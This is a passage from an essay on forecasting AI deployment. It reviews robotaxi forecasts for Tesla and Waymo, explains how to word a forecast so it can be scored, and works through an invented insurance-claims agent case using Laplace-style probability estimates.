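Brooks has been less accurate about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". Cybercabs joined the Austin service eight months later. By early December they were also running in Dallas, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

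The sceptics had good evidence for their view of Tesla as late as June. 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, reported that only about 20 Tesla cars were running unsupervised and that the company had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas. Musk had aimed for 500 by the end of 2025. The Texas total then grew 36-fold in less than six months. A forecast that extended the flat trend of early 2026 would have been badly wrong. Extending the growth since June is no safer, because another 36-fold rise would put about 54,000 Tesla robotaxis on Texas roads by next spring.

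In these cases, people who made forecasts before an unsupervised service existed tended to expect it too soon, while those who made them afterwards tended to underestimate how fast it would spread. Both groups include exceptions, such as Brooks's 2032 forecast and Musk's target of 500 cars, so the pattern is only a reason to check more carefully for the more likely error.

### Wording a forecast so that people can score it

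A forecast needs a setting, a threshold, a rule about human help and a date. It also needs a named data source, because reasonable people count differently.

**Setting.** "Ten cities" is ambiguous. Phoenix and Chandler are two of the 100 biggest US cities but share one Waymo service area. When Waymo launched in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, Compton put its total at 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put it at 13 metropolitan areas. Herger also cites Bloomberg's fleet estimates, which range from more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco to a few dozen in Denver. A forecast that required at least 100 cars per area would have counted only eight.

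**Threshold.** The forecasting site Manifold asked whether Waymo would give public driverless rides on San Francisco freeways by the end of 2024 (*Will Waymo give public driverless rides on any SF freeways*, 2024). A yes required a ride with at least one kilometre of freeway and a passenger who did not work for Waymo or Alphabet, so nobody could dispute that the answer was no. The market had put the chance at 79% at one point, but one miss doesn't prove that it was badly calibrated, because events given a 79% chance should fail to happen about one time in five.

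A threshold can also be much higher than it sounds. The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have bet $10,000 on whether "level 5" cars will be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. Atwood explains in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, on his blog codinghorror, that a level 5 car does all the driving in all conditions except disasters and emergencies. Carmack bet that these cars will be available, but he could lose even if every major city has robotaxis, because a service that closes in heavy snow would not qualify.

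**Human help.** The forecast should name the kinds of human help that count as a failure. Kothari reports that Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles this month without making clear whether the total included supervised miles. Nobody could score a forecast about "autonomous miles" from that announcement.

**Date and source.** RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many autonomous vehicle collisions will the California DMV record* (2023) is a good model for setting a forecast's date and source. The question covered October to December 2023 and used the DMV's count. Forecasting closed on 31 December, but the organisers waited until late January to settle the answer because companies had ten days to report a collision.

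Forecasters should also specify which month's result counts, so that a system doesn't get several chances to pass by luck. Suppose an office's agent handles 200 tasks a month and has a true success rate of 88%. It has about a 22% chance of scoring 90% or more in any one month, but a better than 75% chance of doing so at least once in six months.

### An invented case with insurance claims

Suppose an insurance company with 16 offices tests an AI agent in one of them. (All figures are invented.) The agent handles 2,000 claims, and 1,940 (97%) end correctly. But staff rescue 120 of those by correcting a payment or restarting a stuck claim, so the agent completes 1,820 (91%) correctly without help.

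At the pilot office, 80% of claims are routine, such as a cracked windscreen, and the agent completes 96% of them unaided. The other 20% are unusual, such as a fire in a building that two firms share, and it completes 71% of those. Old records show that the split at the other 15 offices is 55% routine and 45% unusual. Weighting each success rate by its share of claims gives the rate to expect there:

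0.55 × 96% + 0.45 × 71% = 84.75%, or about 85%

The company wants the agent to complete 90% of all claims. Completing every routine claim would raise the total only to 87%. If the routine rate stays at 96%, the agent has to complete about 83% of the unusual claims to reach the target.

The company picks three other offices at random and tries the agent on 200 new claims at each. The agent completes 84% unaided at Ashby, 79% at Burton and 61% at Corby. Given the sample sizes and some uncertainty in the pilot's own rates, chance could produce results from about 79% to 90%. Ashby is close to the prediction, Burton is at the bottom of the range, and Corby is far below it.

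A harder mix of claims cannot explain Corby's result, because even an office that received only unusual claims should score 71%. The agent must therefore be doing worse on claims of the same type. To check, the company splits the Corby results by type and finds that the agent completed 72 of 110 routine claims (65%) and 50 of 90 unusual ones (56%).

The larger fall in routine claims suggests a basic fault. Reviewers find that Corby keeps its policies in an older program, and that the agent reads the customer's excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) from the wrong field. This error caused 48 of the 78 failures. Without it, Corby would have scored 85%, the score predicted from its mix of claims.

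The three trials average 75%. A forecaster who saw only that figure might expect every office to need the same moderate amount of work, when most may need a little and a few may need a great deal.

### Counting the work at each office

Engineers now adapt the agent to the three offices. They write instructions for the kinds of unusual claim specific to each office, repair the connection at Corby and test the agent again on new claims.

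| Office | First trial | After adaptation | Engineering hours | Reaches 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 84% | 92% | 180 | Yes |
| Burton | 79% | 91% | 220 | Yes |
| Corby | 61% | 87% | 500 | No |

The work took an average of 300 hours per office. The engineers have 3,000 hours available in 2027, so at that rate they can adapt only 10 of the 12 remaining offices.

The forecast is that in December 2027, at least 9 of the 12 remaining offices will complete 90% or more of their claims correctly, without staff correcting, restarting or finishing any of those claims. Staff may approve a payment as long as they don't change it. An outside auditor will take the figures from the claims log by the end of January 2028.

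### From three offices to a probability

Two of the three trial offices passed, which is very little evidence about the other 12. One simple method, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts by treating every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After two passes and one failure, the chance that the next office passes is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%.

If the pass rate were known to be exactly 60%, the chance of at least nine passes in 12 would be 23%. But the rate could easily be 40% or 80%, and all the offices would share it because they use the same agent. Averaging over every possible rate gives the chance of exactly k passes in n offices:

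P(k) = 12(k + 1)(k + 2)(n + 1 − k) / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4)]

With 12 offices, the probabilities of 9, 10, 11 and 12 passes add up to 37%. Uncertainty about the pass rate raises the chance of reaching the target here, because the target of nine is higher than the roughly seven passes expected at a 60% rate. If the trials had gone better, with three passes out of three, the uncertainty would have lowered that chance. The estimated rate would be 80%, and treating it as certain would give 79% instead of the correct 73%.

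The 37% applies only if the engineers reach all 12 offices. If they reach ten, nine of the ten must pass, and the probability falls to 18%. The work of adapting the agent to each office can therefore halve the estimate, even though the agent is no worse.

The 18% depends on these assumptions:

- The 12 offices resemble the three trial offices.
- The mix of claims stays at 55/45 through 2027.
- Before the trials, every pass rate was equally likely.
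- The engineers have 3,000 hours, and each office takes 300 on average.
- An office that the engineers don't reach will fail.
- An office that passes after adaptation still passes in December.
- The AI model behind the agent stays the same all year.

The result depends most on whether Corby is typical and how many hours each office takes. If Corby is a one-off, the relevant record is two passes out of two.

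| Hours per office | Offices adapted | Probability if Corby is typical | Probability if Corby is a one-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or fewer | 12 | 37% | 64% |
| About 270 | 11 | 27% | 55% |
| 300 | 10 | 18% | 42% |
| About 330 | 9 | 8% | 25% |

These two assumptions are linked. If none of the 12 offices uses Corby's older program, the average time per office probably falls to about 200 hours, as at Ashby and Burton. The engineers could then adapt all 12, and the estimated probability would be 64%. If four offices use the older program, the average stays at 300 hours and the estimate stays near 18%. The company can find out by asking each office which program it uses, which would take an afternoon and improve the forecast more than any further calculation.

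### Common mistakes and new evidence

The worst mistake in this case would be to take the 97% in the supplier's report and conclude that every office will pass comfortably. A subtler mistake would be to correct that figure for human help and the mix of claims, get 85%, and conclude that no office can pass. The 85% applies to the agent before adaptation, but the forecast is for the agent after up to a year of work.

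Forecasters also tend to react to whatever news is most prominent. The table shows how far some possible news should move the 18%.

| New evidence | Revised probability |
|---|---|
| The pilot office handles 10,000 more claims, still at 91% | 18% |
| The company doubles the engineers' hours | 37% |
| None of the 12 offices uses the older program | 64% |
| The first four offices adapted all pass | 62% |
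| Three of the first four pass | 15% |
| Two of the first four pass | Close to 0 |

More claims at the pilot office would provide no evidence about the other offices. Three passes out of four lowers the estimate slightly, because with ten offices the company can reach its target with at most one failure, and it has already had one. After two failures, it can reach the target only if it finds time for the last two offices.

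If the engineers begin with the easiest offices, four early passes are weaker evidence than the table implies, because the offices with the older program come later. The company could correct for this by including one of those offices among the first four.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the model will stay the same. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a better model arrives by summer, and that it would raise the probability of success to 50%. The forecast then becomes

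⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 18% = 29%

Both new inputs are guesses, but leaving them out means assuming that no better model will arrive, which would have been a poor assumption in any recent year. When a new model appears, the company should test it on fresh claims from Ashby, Burton and Corby before changing the forecast. If all three offices pass with the new model and the adaptation hours stay the same, the probability rises to about 51%. If the model also cuts adaptation to 250 hours per office, the probability rises to 73%.
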